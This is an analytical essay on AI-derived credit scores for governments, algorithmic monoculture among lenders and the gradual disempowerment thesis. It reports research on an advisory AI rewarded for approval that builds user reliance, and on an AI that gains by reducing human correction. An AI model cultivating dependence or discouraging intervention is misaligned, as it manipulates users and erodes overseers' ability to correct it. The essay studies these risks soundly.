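A doctor who departs from an AI system's advice may have to defend that choice in court. There are few real cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who harmed a patient after receiving AI advice on a drug dose. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual dose did not protect the doctor in the same way.

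Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a more common situation in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They told 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. When an AI system had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, about 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the system had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. The gap narrowed when participants learned how often the system raised false alarms.

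A radiologist who doubts an AI system's warning can usually order another test, which the patient or an insurer pays for. Dismissing the warning saves the radiologist very little, and if the warning turns out to be right, the patient can use the radiologist's disagreement as evidence in a lawsuit. This is the clearest example of a penalty for departing from a machine's assessment. However, the jurors in these experiments read short summaries and decided alone, whereas real juries hear experts and deliberate. The experiments also don't show that doctors have begun to defer to AI because of liability.

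### Is the penalty what matters?

The comparison between lenders and judges supports the hypothesis but can't prove it, because the two differ in many other ways. Judges have a tradition of independence and see a defendant's case as theirs to decide, while a mortgage company has thousands of similar applications to process at a profit. Researchers also tend to study scores that became famous for changing behaviour, so scores that people ignored, whether or not they were penalised for it, are less likely to have been studied.

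Loans that lenders kept allow a fairer test, since the companies were the same and the borrowers similar, but no buyer could punish lenders for departing from the guidelines. If lenders had followed the cutoff only to avoid penalties, it should have disappeared among these loans. Bubb and Kaufman found instead that both the number of these loans and their default rate jumped at 620. Lenders may have hoped to sell some of them when they made them. But they also ran loans they meant to keep through the same software, so they probably applied the buyers' rule to decisions it didn't govern.

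Human judgement did not return when Fannie Mae dropped its minimum credit score. Until November 2025 the company required a score of at least 620 for loans that go through its software, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score for loans* (2025). The company's own risk model, rather than a loan officer, now sets the threshold, and Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* predicted a negligible effect on the number of approvals. Lenders still have to supply an outside credit score with every loan they sell to the company.

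## Would AI-derived scores bind governments more tightly than credit ratings?

S&P publishes one rating for France and reviews it a few times a year. An AI system could score France again after every amendment to the budget, at very little extra cost. Ministers might find such a score harder to defy than a rating, but most of the features that would make it harder to defy could also give governments more discretion.

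### A price for each bill

A credit rating gives a finance minister little information about any single policy. S&P can warn France that large deficits may lower its rating by a notch, and the minister can still reply that the suspended pension reform is not the problem. A separate score for each bill would make that reply less convincing. If an AI system estimated that a pension bill would add 12 basis points to French yields, opponents could quote the figure in the debate and lenders could react before the vote.

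The same detail could help a government that wants to spend. A government that fears a downgrade has to guess which cuts would prevent it, and may cut more than it needs to. If it could simulate alternatives, it might find that lenders object much more to the automatic yearly increases in a pension bill than to the higher starting pension. It could then drop the increases and keep the higher starting pension, which its voters care about.

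Estimates for single bills would be hard to check, though. A ministry that simulates 40 versions of a bill can pass only one, so it never finds out what the other 39 would have done. Defaults by rated governments are also far too rare to show whether the right estimate for a bill was 12 basis points or 4. Careful lenders would give such small figures little weight.

Rating a borrower takes analysts' time. Cheap AI-derived scores could extend market pressure to the decisions of towns, hospitals and universities that have never had a rating. But they could also weaken that pressure, because a parliament, a trade union or a newspaper could afford to produce a rival score. At present, a minister who disagrees with all three large agencies has few other assessments to cite.

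### When the extra interest outweighs the programme

Suppose a government judges that a childcare programme's annual benefits exceed its running costs by 0.3% of GDP. Suppose also that an AI-derived score leads lenders to add 50 basis points to the yield on the government's new bonds, about what Afonso and colleagues associate with one notch of a credit rating. If the government owes 100% of GDP and refinances an eighth of that each year, as in the earlier calculation, the extra interest rises in equal steps from 0.0625% of GDP in the first year to 0.5% in the eighth.

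The extra interest reaches 0.3125% of GDP in year five, when it first exceeds the programme's yearly benefit. Cumulative extra interest exceeds cumulative benefits only in year nine. A government that faces an election in four years could therefore defy the score and leave its successors to pay most of the extra interest.

Once the government has refinanced all its debt, each extra basis point of interest costs it 0.01% of GDP a year. The programme therefore stays worthwhile indefinitely if the score adds less than 30 basis points.

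| | Extra yield on new bonds | Highest yearly cost (% of GDP) | Cost passes yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lenders follow the score | 50 | 0.50 | in year 5 |
| Half of lenders follow it | 25 | 0.25 | never |
| Four models say 50, 10, 10 and 10 | 20 | 0.20 | never |
| Four models say 100, 80, 20 and 0 | 50 | 0.50 | in year 5 |
| Good results cut it to zero after three years | 50, then 0 | 0.19 | never |
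| Bad results double it after three years | 50, then 100 | 1.00 | in year 4 |

The second row assumes that the yield is a simple average of the yields lenders ask for. If the lenders who ignore the score have money to spare, they will buy the cheap bonds and shrink the extra yield further. A government close to the limit of what it can repay is in more danger, because a bad score can prevent it from repaying even if only a minority of lenders follow the score.

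Disagreement between models helps the government only if it lowers the average. One harsh model among three mild ones does little harm, but four models that scatter widely around 50 basis points cost as much as four that agree. (The table assumes that lenders use each model equally.)

Revising the score after good results also does not lower the interest rate on bonds the government has already sold. Bonds from the first three years carry the higher rate until they fall due, so the mistaken score costs 1.5% of GDP over ten years, against benefits of 3%. The yearly cost stays below the yearly benefit throughout only if the score is revised before the government sells its bonds in year five.

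All these figures include the extra interest as a loss to the country. Some of it would go to citizens who own government bonds, directly or through their pension funds, so the country's loss would be smaller.

### Would the penalty on pensions and benefits fade?

Rating agencies seem to mark governments down for spending that is hard to cut partly because they want their ratings to stay stable. A provider that updated its score continuously would not need that precaution. This suggests that governments could gain freedom over pensions and unemployment benefit, which is the best reason to doubt that AI-derived scores would have the same effect as ratings.

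The country in the earlier case merits AA today but gets an A, because its rating would otherwise have to fall too far at once in a severe recession. At 50 basis points a notch, it pays an extra 150 basis points in each ordinary year. A continuous score could stay at AA until the recession came and then fall to BBB+, where the agency's rating would end up anyway. The country would save the 150 basis points in ordinary years and pay no more in the recession.

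In practice the saving would be smaller. Someone who lends for ten years may well still hold the bond when a recession comes, so they will want to be paid for that risk in advance. A better score would remove only the part of the markdown that exceeds the real risk.

Hardwiring could also bring the penalty back, because investors want steady ratings mainly when rules oblige them to trade after a change. Barta and Johnston note that S&P consulted the market in 2008 and found this preference strongest for high ratings, which rich countries usually have. If regulators wrote an AI-derived score into similar rules, a score that changed daily could force funds to trade every day. Investors would ask for a steadier score, and its provider would then have the same reason as the rating agencies to be cautious about inflexible spending. The penalty is therefore most likely to fade where no rule mentions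 the score, but governments can also ignore the score most easily there.

A drawback of fast scores is that they give a policy no time to produce results. Agencies try to act only on lasting changes, since economic data often lag behind events, and this unintentionally gives governments that time. If an agency left its rating alone for the first three years of the childcare programme and then saw good results, the government would pay no extra interest. With a fast score initially based on the worst case, it would pay extra interest of 1.5% of GDP for the same successful programme. A cautious government might never start the programme, and then there would be no results to correct the score.

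Bond markets already react quickly, however. Yields change by the minute, and Britain's government dropped most of its 2022 budget within 24 days, with no AI-derived score involved. A fast score would change more for borrowers whose debt rarely trades, such as towns and many poor countries, because lenders don't yet have an up-to-date price for their debt.

### If lenders share a model

The table shows that much depends on whether lenders rely on separate judgements. Three agencies dominate the ratings market, so AI could considerably increase the number of independent scorers. It could also reduce that number if one model is so good that every lender wants to use it.

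Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed why a better shared model can produce worse decisions. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and chance decides which firm goes first. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm that is also available to the other firm. Under two fairly mild conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what the other does. Yet when both use it, both are worse off than if they had each used their own rankings.

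A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three candidates, two good and one unsuitable. A firm's own ranking puts the unsuitable one first 10% of the time and second 40% of the time. The algorithm does better, with 5% and 33%. A firm's chance of hiring the unsuitable candidate, averaged over going first and second, is then as follows:

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
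|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 18.5% | 19.25% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | about 12.2% | 19% |

Using the algorithm is better in either column, so both firms use it and end up at 19%, when they could have had 18.5%. A firm that hires second from a shared list has to take the list's second choice. With a separate ranking, it would reassess the remaining candidates.

Lenders don't compete in this way, since many of them can buy bonds from the same government, but they can still end up with a less accurate market price if they share a model. Suppose 25 lenders each misjudge the right spread by about 60 basis points, independently of one another. Their average is then wrong by only about 12 basis points (60 divided by the square root of 25). If they all switch to a model that is typically wrong by 20, each lender's estimate becomes three times as accurate, but the typical error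 in the market's price rises from about 12 basis points to 20.

Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that critics exaggerate these dangers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) rejects the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. If there are 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten people go without however many algorithms employers use. Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously, but point out that someone could combine the separate models into one. In the bond example, a model that averaged the 25 lenders' estimates would be off by 12 basis points, the same as the market. It is unclear whether competing firms would hand over their models for this. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much welfare a hiring market can lose, and also concludes that shared algorithms seem to pose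 no grave risk to overall welfare in that setting.

The defence based on a fixed number of jobs is weaker for government debt. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, a candidate would have a better chance with many algorithms than with one. Lenders are more like those firms, because no rule fixes their total lending to governments. If lenders shared one model, a government it scored badly could lose most of them at once, although some of their money would go to other governments and lower those governments' borrowing costs.

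Hedden and Raghavan also accept that a shared algorithm tends to favour candidates about whom there is less uncertainty. For governments, that would mean higher borrowing costs if they adopt policies nobody has tried.

More scoring firms would not guarantee more varied scores. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) suggests that competing providers may settle on the same predictions simply because they have better representations of the data. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, whereas people in the same games learned to differ.

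*When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market run by AI agents. The agents began in extreme agreement, but whether they kept agreeing depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded to their choices. A bond market usually rewards disagreement too, because a lender who buys while others sell gets the bonds cheaply. It may not do so when a government is near its limit, because the other lenders' pessimism can cause a default, and the lender who bought then loses money.

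### What central banks fear

Central banks have mostly considered a faster version of this problem, in which AI systems trade as well as assess. In April 2025, the Bank of England accepted in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI could make markets more efficient, but warned that advanced trading strategies might lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. A year later, members of parliament accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was using simulations to study the risks, including herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June, its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that trading agents reacting in unison might require new regulation (Constantin, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In its November assessment, the Bank again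 discussed agents that respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

In the same month, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned of traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The Federal Reserve had just reported that 87% of the contacts it surveyed named AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure provides little evidence about herding, because the survey worries listed in Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) are cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in their earnings.

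These are warnings about what could happen, mainly in trading, not findings that AI has already made lenders abandon a government. They matter to governments partly because, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), investors who borrow to invest and react quickly to news are a growing presence in government bond markets.

Research for the ECB suggests that herding depends on the kind of AI. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors who had to decide whether to withdraw from a fund that would fail if too many left. One group of algorithms, which learned by trial and error, all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive the withdrawals. Each failure during training had lowered the value they gave to staying, and once they had left, they could no longer learn that staying was usually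 safe.

In the experiment, language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was of middling strength, and staying or withdrawing each made sense if others did the same, identical models with identical instructions disagreed about what the others would do. When each model received its own imprecise information about the fund, their beliefs became more alike and they acted together. Many lenders could therefore use the same language model and still disagree about a government. A published score might lead them to agree, as ratings can with human lenders, but the experiment did not test a public signal.

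### Checking the score and gaming it

A government that wants to resist a score has to show where the score is wrong. The US government could do this when S&P downgraded it in 2011, because officials could check the agency's figures. An AI model might offer no such figures, and a government that can't identify a mistake will find it hard to persuade lenders that there is one. Some tools are meant to explain what AI systems do, but S&P Global notes that banks don't yet widely use them.

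But lenders and regulators also have reason to distrust a score that nobody can explain, and may refuse to write it into their rules. Human committees are opaque too, but anyone with access to an AI model can test it in a way that is impossible with a committee, by having it rate the same country a thousand times with one fact changed each time. They might discover that the model marks countries down for their unemployment insurance, whatever their finances look like. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring, where discrimination may be easier to detect when a single algorithm makes the decisions.

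The same access makes a score easier to game. Suppose all lenders use one model, and rewording a budget lowers a government's yield by 20 basis points while a real reform lowers it by 5. If lenders instead divide equally among ten models and the rewording works on only one, it lowers the yield by 2 basis points, while the reform works on all ten and still lowers it by 5. Hedden and Raghavan draw this contrast from an earlier model of strategic effort, but they add that candidates facing many algorithms might still choose to game just one.

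Governments could game the scores by changing their documents while keeping their policies, much as companies dropped negative words once machines were reading their reports. This would favour governments that can afford to search for the right wording. A provider could respond by keeping its model secret or changing it often, but this would make it harder for honest governments to learn what lenders wanted.

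### If the score is more accurate than the minister

The more accurate a score is, the more reason lenders have to follow it, and the more it costs a government in interest to ignore it. An accurate score would lower borrowing costs for governments that agencies currently underrate and raise them for governments that agencies overrate, whose ministers could not fairly call the score unjust.

Suppose the 50 basis points in the childcare example are exactly right. If lenders lose half their money in a default, the score implies that the programme raises the yearly risk of default by one percentage point. A minister who insists that the risk has not changed would be wrong, and ministers lose no valuable freedom by deferring to a better forecast of whether lenders will be repaid. Ministers also have an interest in optimistic forecasts, as Greece's revised deficits showed, and later taxpayers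 bear the consequences.

Whether to run the programme is a different question. Two parliaments could believe the same forecast, and one could accept the extra risk for the sake of the children while the other refused it, without either being wrong about the facts. A repayment score also leaves out most of what governments are for. Lenders lose money when a government defaults but not when hospital waiting lists grow, unless the delays eventually reduce tax revenue. A government could improve its score for years by neglecting people whose hardship never affects its accounts.

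The two questions overlap because governments often default when repayment would require cuts or taxes that voters won't accept. A good model of repayment therefore has to predict what voters will tolerate. If a country's voters reliably protect pensions, an accurate score may be lower for that reason, and the country may have to pay more to borrow. Ministers who want a better score then have to show that voters have changed their minds or will have less say.

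Accuracy can't settle every dispute about risk either. When scores are self-fulfilling, a good forecast and a bad one can each lead to the outcome they predict, and people have good reason to prefer the good outcome.

Officials may also trust an accurate score on questions it was never designed to answer. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the body that monitors risks to the EU's financial system, warns that an AI's success at one task leads people to expect similar accuracy at others. It cites experiments by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed advice they knew came from AI even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests. People quickly lose trust in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes, but a sovereign default score might go many years without a visible mistake.

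In the childcare example, the programme's value of 0.3% of GDP is a judgement about what matters, and it can't be derived from any record of past repayments. If parliament decided that the programme was worth 0.6% of GDP a year, the extra interest caused by the same accurate score would stop growing at 0.5% and never outweigh the programme's value.

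## When would obedience to scores become gradual disempowerment?

If a parliament drops a childcare programme because an AI-derived score has made it too expensive, the parliament has lost that decision to its lenders, who are people or institutions that manage money for people. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it in their 2025 paper, is much broader because it concerns humanity as a whole.

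### The argument from human labour

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But it may matter more that no economy or government has ever been able to run without human work and thought. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking a revolt. The paper's main comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. Because these states depend less on taxes, they can more easily ignore their citizens.

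If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, states and companies would need people less. Competition would push them to switch, since a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. Governments would also want to keep up with rival states and cut administrative costs. Switching would give them more control too, because AI systems don't take bribes, build private power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

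Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, until neither voters nor politicians had much effect on the decisions that mattered. The paper calls this stage relative disempowerment, and people might be richer than ever during it. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer command enough resources to meet their basic needs. None of this requires an AI system to seek power. The paper's argument rests on history and reasoning about incentives, and it gives no probability of its own for the outcome.

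### What lenders would add

The paper also argues that the economy, the state and culture can draw one another away from human interests. It describes money influencing governments through lobbying, campaign donations, corruption and politicians' wish to please powerful industries. It does not discuss government debt, creditors or credit ratings, and its closest remark is that financial markets might become too fast for people to take part in.

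Creditors could give governments a fourth incentive to replace people. Even a government that feared no rivals, didn't care about efficiency and fully trusted its officials would have to sell bonds. If lenders' models rated countries with automated budgeting as safer, a government that kept human budget officials would pay higher interest. No lender is known to rate governments this way, though S&P expects AI to affect its assessments of banks within a few years.

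Lenders might also come to value different policies. They now benefit when people earn more, because taxes on wages help to repay the debt. Suppose a government borrows €10 billion for schools, and the schooling raises the pupils' lifetime wages by €40 billion in today's money. At a tax rate of 30%, the government recovers €12 billion, so an accurate repayment score should improve. Now suppose AI does most jobs and the same schooling raises wages by only €10 billion. The government recovers €3 billion, and the score should get worse even if the pupils benefit just as much in every other way.

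An accurate score would then penalise spending on people just as the state was ceasing to need their work. This is the rentier-state problem again, with lenders enforcing it. This scenario depends on AI greatly reducing how much education raises wages, which is itself a conjecture.

### Who would be in charge?

Scores that are costly to ignore could take power from voters without taking it from everyone. The table separates three outcomes.

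| Outcome | Who still steers | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders overrule voters | Human lenders | The government has no other way to finance itself |
| Officials defer to machines that serve lenders | Human lenders, through AI systems | Officials stop checking the scores and lose the skill to do so |
| AI systems score, trade and advise, and no human group steers | Nobody | Lenders lose control too, independent information disappears, and people can't reverse the change |

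Only the last row matches the full thesis of gradual disempowerment. Lenders can overrule voters without any AI, as nearly happened in Greece in 2010, but that transfers power from some people to others. If officials then leave the analysis to machines, lenders gain still more power, because nobody in the finance ministry can show them where a score is wrong. But the lenders can still change what their systems reward.

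Humans would lose control entirely only if the lenders gave it up too. A pension fund would let AI systems choose its criteria, models and trades until its managers could neither understand the choices nor change them. One system would score a government, others would trade on the score, and another would advise the government on how to improve it. Each system might do what its owner had asked. Savers would still get their returns and ministers would still sign budgets, but no person would have chosen the resulting policies.

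The change would also have to last. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost their influence and, permanently, any realistic means of restoring it. A country that follows its creditors' wishes for ten years and then recovers its freedom does not meet that test.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, warns that deferring to AI is not in itself disempowering or harmful. A minister who follows a forecast because it is usually right, and who could stop, has given up very little. The study also suggests how a drift toward disempowerment could begin before AI systems act alone. Workers would first compete with teams of people and AI assistants, and those teams might win on speed or skill even if their output reflected human values less well. A bond analyst whose AI assistant drafts every country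 report is already part of such a team, although nobody has shown that these reports reflect human values any less well.

### How officials could lose the ability to judge

Mortgage lenders applied the score cutoff even to loans they kept, when no buyer could have penalised them for ignoring it. A finance ministry could do something similar, and recent papers have tried to model how.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI that can only give advice. Let ε be the share of decisions in which a person does what the advice says. After each message,

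new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η stays the same, ε settles at η/(η + δ). For example, if each report closes 2% of the gap to complete reliance and 1% of existing reliance fades between reports, the reader ends up following two-thirds of the advice.

People who already rely on an adviser tend to approve of its answers more, so rewarding an AI for approval can favour messages that build reliance. Oberman proves that building reliance increases the AI's total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough. In the paper's numerical example, it is worthwhile in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. Even at 16 rounds, it is worthwhile only in the first message, and reliance rises by only one percentage point. In an open-ended relationship with the same numbers, reliance would keep rising until the person followed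 about 47% of the advice.

A safety check at the start is therefore a poor guide to how much control the person will eventually lose, because the advice itself changes how much they rely on it. A fixed cap on reliance would limit the loss, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove the incentive to build reliance, but neither would undo what earlier advice has already changed.

These formal results cover one person and one adviser, so applying them to a ministry is conjecture. The model leaves out people who use the advice to form a different plan, as good civil servants routinely do. It also assumes that people can ignore the advice without penalty. Where lenders charge more when a score is ignored, an official may follow the score without believing it, and so keep an independent opinion for a while.

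Oberman's model leaves out the loss of skill, which is the centre of Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Sahoo argues that governments chasing one visible crisis after another hand more decisions to fast AI systems and let their own expertise decay. With the paper's main values, an institution's capacity to contest AI decisions changes each year as follows:

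next year's capacity = capacity × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

Here D is the share of decisions the institution delegates, and U is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 if not. A ministry that delegated everything and never practised would keep 83% of its capacity after one year and about 16% after ten. In the simulations, it takes 15 to 20 years for capacity to fall so low that an institution can't realistically recover. It takes 40 to 50 years with slower rates of decay, and 8 to 12 with faster ones.

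The equation has no term for learning, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Sahoo therefore assumes irreversibility, and the simulations can't confirm it. The historical check is also weak, because it puts American federal spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and at about 86% of the federal budget, even though that budget was roughly $2.7 trillion. The general mechanism is still plausible, since people who never make a forecast forget how. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over. A ministry could then find nobody to hire even before AI was good at the job.

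An official can also keep the power to overrule but never use it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an AI system that treats its goal as settled and places no value on human correction. Such a system can expect to achieve more if people intervene less, even if its goal is human welfare. This follows almost directly from the paper's assumptions, but it is an open question how strong the incentive to reduce intervention would be and whether any real system fits those assumptions.

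To check a score, skilled officials also need growth forecasts, tax data and accounts of conditions in the country that don't come from the system that produced it. If the statistics office, the central bank and the lenders all relied on the same few models, they would all seem to confirm a mistaken score. A self-fulfilling score would be even harder to catch, because the outcome would match it. No government is known to be near this point. Cheap AI could also supply the rival assessments that ministers lack today.

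### The owners of the money

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that the money would still belong to people. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. They could have AI invest for them, much as savers use fund managers now, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. On this view, people who disliked what their funds rewarded could tell them to reward something else.

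Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment thesis either depend on misaligned AI, which doesn't reliably pursue what people want from it, or end with a few people holding most of the power. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

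One of the paper's co-authors replied in a LessWrong comment that owners may fail to hold the right assets while the economy is changing radically, and that their property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. Ownership can also become a formality. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say in how it raises the money or how the government spends it. The paper itself mentions England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

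Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state, so it was unclear what would change for people who live on capital. Another commenter thought the royal example supported the opposite conclusion. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave up power peacefully with those cases in mind. If AI followed that pattern, some countries would lose power violently before others gave it up peacefully, so the process would not be gradual.

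For bond markets, Davidson's objection seems right but incomplete. The trustees of a pension fund can change its investment rules, and they will notice if the returns stop. But a fund that ignores an accurate score alone may still get lower returns or take on more risk. The owners would then have a serious coordination problem, which is different from having no power.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment thesis argue from competition. If one group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and a rival group adds the condition that humans must stay in charge, they expect the group without the condition to win. Critics reply that the condition could be only a small disadvantage, because the rival group's AI can compete in all the same ways and still leave people the final say over what to do with the gains.

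The critics have the stronger argument about governments. A finance ministry could use AI for every forecast and still put the budget to a vote. If lenders charged an extra 5 basis points for the delay, a government that owed 100% of GDP would eventually pay an extra 0.05% of GDP a year, which is a modest price for keeping parliament's vote. Lenders also can't drive a country out of existence the way a competitor can drive a company out of business.

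### Warnings and resistance

Davidson expects leaders with trustworthy AI to ask it where they are heading and to act on the answer, because presidents and chief executives don't want to lose their own power either. The co-author replied that it matters whom the AI serves. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, politicians may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that.

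Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side. Companies might stop offering truthful AI on awkward subjects because customers preferred flattery, and governments might prefer systems that justified what they were already doing. Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still thought the threat fairly small, because AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and that honesty may carry over to answers they can't check.

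Honest advice might do little to help governments defy a score when defiance is expensive, though. Suppose a minister asks whether to defy one, and the adviser correctly answers that it would cost 0.5% of GDP a year and that neighbouring countries are going to comply. Complying may then be the best choice for each government, even if all of them would prefer that none did. The adviser could suggest that the governments refuse together, but somebody would still have to negotiate the agreement.

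*Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out the strikes, protest movements and political conflicts that people start when they dislike where things are going. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology may open a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

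The Eurozone crisis supports this in part, since Greek politicians did try to put their creditors' terms to a vote. It also shows how lenders can discourage resistance. A lender may see a protest as a sign that the government won't be able to make its planned savings, and charge more interest, as apparently happened in France in October 2026. Opposition can therefore make a policy more expensive to change, until a government decides to break with its lenders.

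### Refusing to pay

Governments can make that break, because bondholders have few ways to seize a country's assets. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP at 4% interest and has a deficit of 5% of GDP. If it stopped paying, it would save 4% of GDP and need only another 1% from higher taxes or spending cuts. A default would also hurt the country's own banks and pension funds, so the true cost could be much higher. Greece had a far harder choice in 2009, because its deficit was about 15% of GDP and most of that was not interest.

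Central banks can relieve the pressure without a default, as the ECB did in 2012. Officials chose to do this, which is evidence against any claim that market pressure is permanent once it takes hold. AI traders wouldn't obviously change this, because a central bank that can create euros can buy bonds from a machine as easily as from a person. The full thesis would hold only if officials could no longer make such a decision, perhaps because they no longer trusted their own judgement over a model's recommendation not to act.

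Davidson expects coordination to be manageable, because only a few companies and states lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly. *Gradual Disempowerment* is less hopeful, warning that limiting AI means giving up economic gains, so companies will look for ways around the limits, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. The ECB's promise needed much less cooperation, since one institution could make it for the whole euro area. A poor country that borrows in dollars has no such institution to support it.

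## What could keep room for human decisions?

In the 2008 financial crisis, securities built on risky American mortgages collapsed even though rating agencies had given them top grades. Legislators have been trying to reduce the agencies' power since then. How much they have achieved is the best available guide to whether anyone could reduce the influence of AI-derived scores.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

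The United States went furthest. Section 939A of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform act gave federal agencies a year to remove every reference to credit ratings from their regulations and substitute their own standards. Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, counts about 2,000 such references in early 2010. By the end of 2016, regulators had implemented only a minority of the act's requirements on ratings.

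According to Partnoy's *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017), bank supervisors made the most progress in reducing reliance on ratings. A bank may still look at a rating, but it has to document other evidence that a borrower can repay and make the decision itself. Elsewhere, reliance on ratings continued or grew. Federal law still required investment-grade ratings for some loans to highway and water projects, and in 2016 the telecoms regulator wrote a BBB- rating into a new rule. The act did not bind states, cities or pension funds. California's public employees' fund increased its reliance in 2015 by accepting ratings only from S&P, Moody's and Fitch.

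The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, finished removing references to credit ratings from its rules in June 2023. The last rule it changed was Regulation M, which limits trading by the banks and companies involved in selling a new security and had exempted bonds rated investment grade. Davis Polk's *SEC removes references to credit ratings from Regulation M* reports that the exemption now depends on a probability of default from a structural credit risk model. Such a model estimates how likely a company's assets are to become worth less than its debts. Lizarraga (2023), an SEC commissioner, supported the change as a way to carry out section 939A while limiting manipulation.

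These models are much older than modern AI, and the rule covers companies, not governments. Still, a law against relying on scores led a regulator to replace a committee's grade with a computed one. The next regulator that needs a substitute for ratings could choose an AI-derived score for the same reasons.

The European Union moved more cautiously. In 2013 it set out to remove all references to ratings from its law by 2020, but only if it could find alternatives, and its capital rules for banks still use ratings. It also regulated when agencies may rate its member states. Under the rules, which Mennillo and Sinclair describe in *A hard nut to crack*, an agency must publish a calendar of its reviews, look at each country at least every six months, and announce results on a Friday after trading closes. It can issue at most three unsolicited ratings of a country a year.

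The European calendar for sovereign credit ratings gives governments and investors a weekend to think before markets reopen, but speculation can also build ahead of a scheduled date, as it did over Portugal in October 2016. Agencies can depart from the calendar if they explain why, and S&P downgraded France six weeks early in October 2025. The calendar would not apply to an AI-derived score that changed every hour, because European law does not count a purely statistical score as a credit rating.

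### Why lenders kept using ratings

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, published principles in 2010 for reducing reliance on credit ratings. When it reviewed progress in 2014, it found that reliance persisted, especially in private contracts, investment mandates and collateral agreements. Regulators had not written most of these, so they could not simply delete the ratings from them.

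Kruck's explanation is path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make it costly to change course. After decades of borrowing the agencies' judgement, regulators had no staff to replace it. Every substitute had a serious defect:

- Rules that ignored risk had already encouraged banks to buy riskier assets.
- Spreads would have made booms and busts worse.
- Banks' own ratings would have let them judge their own investments, and small banks lacked the expertise.

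Official use also helped make ratings a habit. Kruck compares this official use to a grant of ten units of power, with which the agencies gained a hundred more over 25 years, so taking back the original ten would hardly matter. Kruck also argues that stricter supervision has made the agencies look more trustworthy.

Mennillo and Sinclair think the role of regulation is overstated, because investors were using ratings before regulators did. They say ratings provide a "common language of risk", which lets lenders who know little about a borrower compare it with others. A common language needs few suppliers, and the same three agencies dominate even though there are more than 80 in the world.

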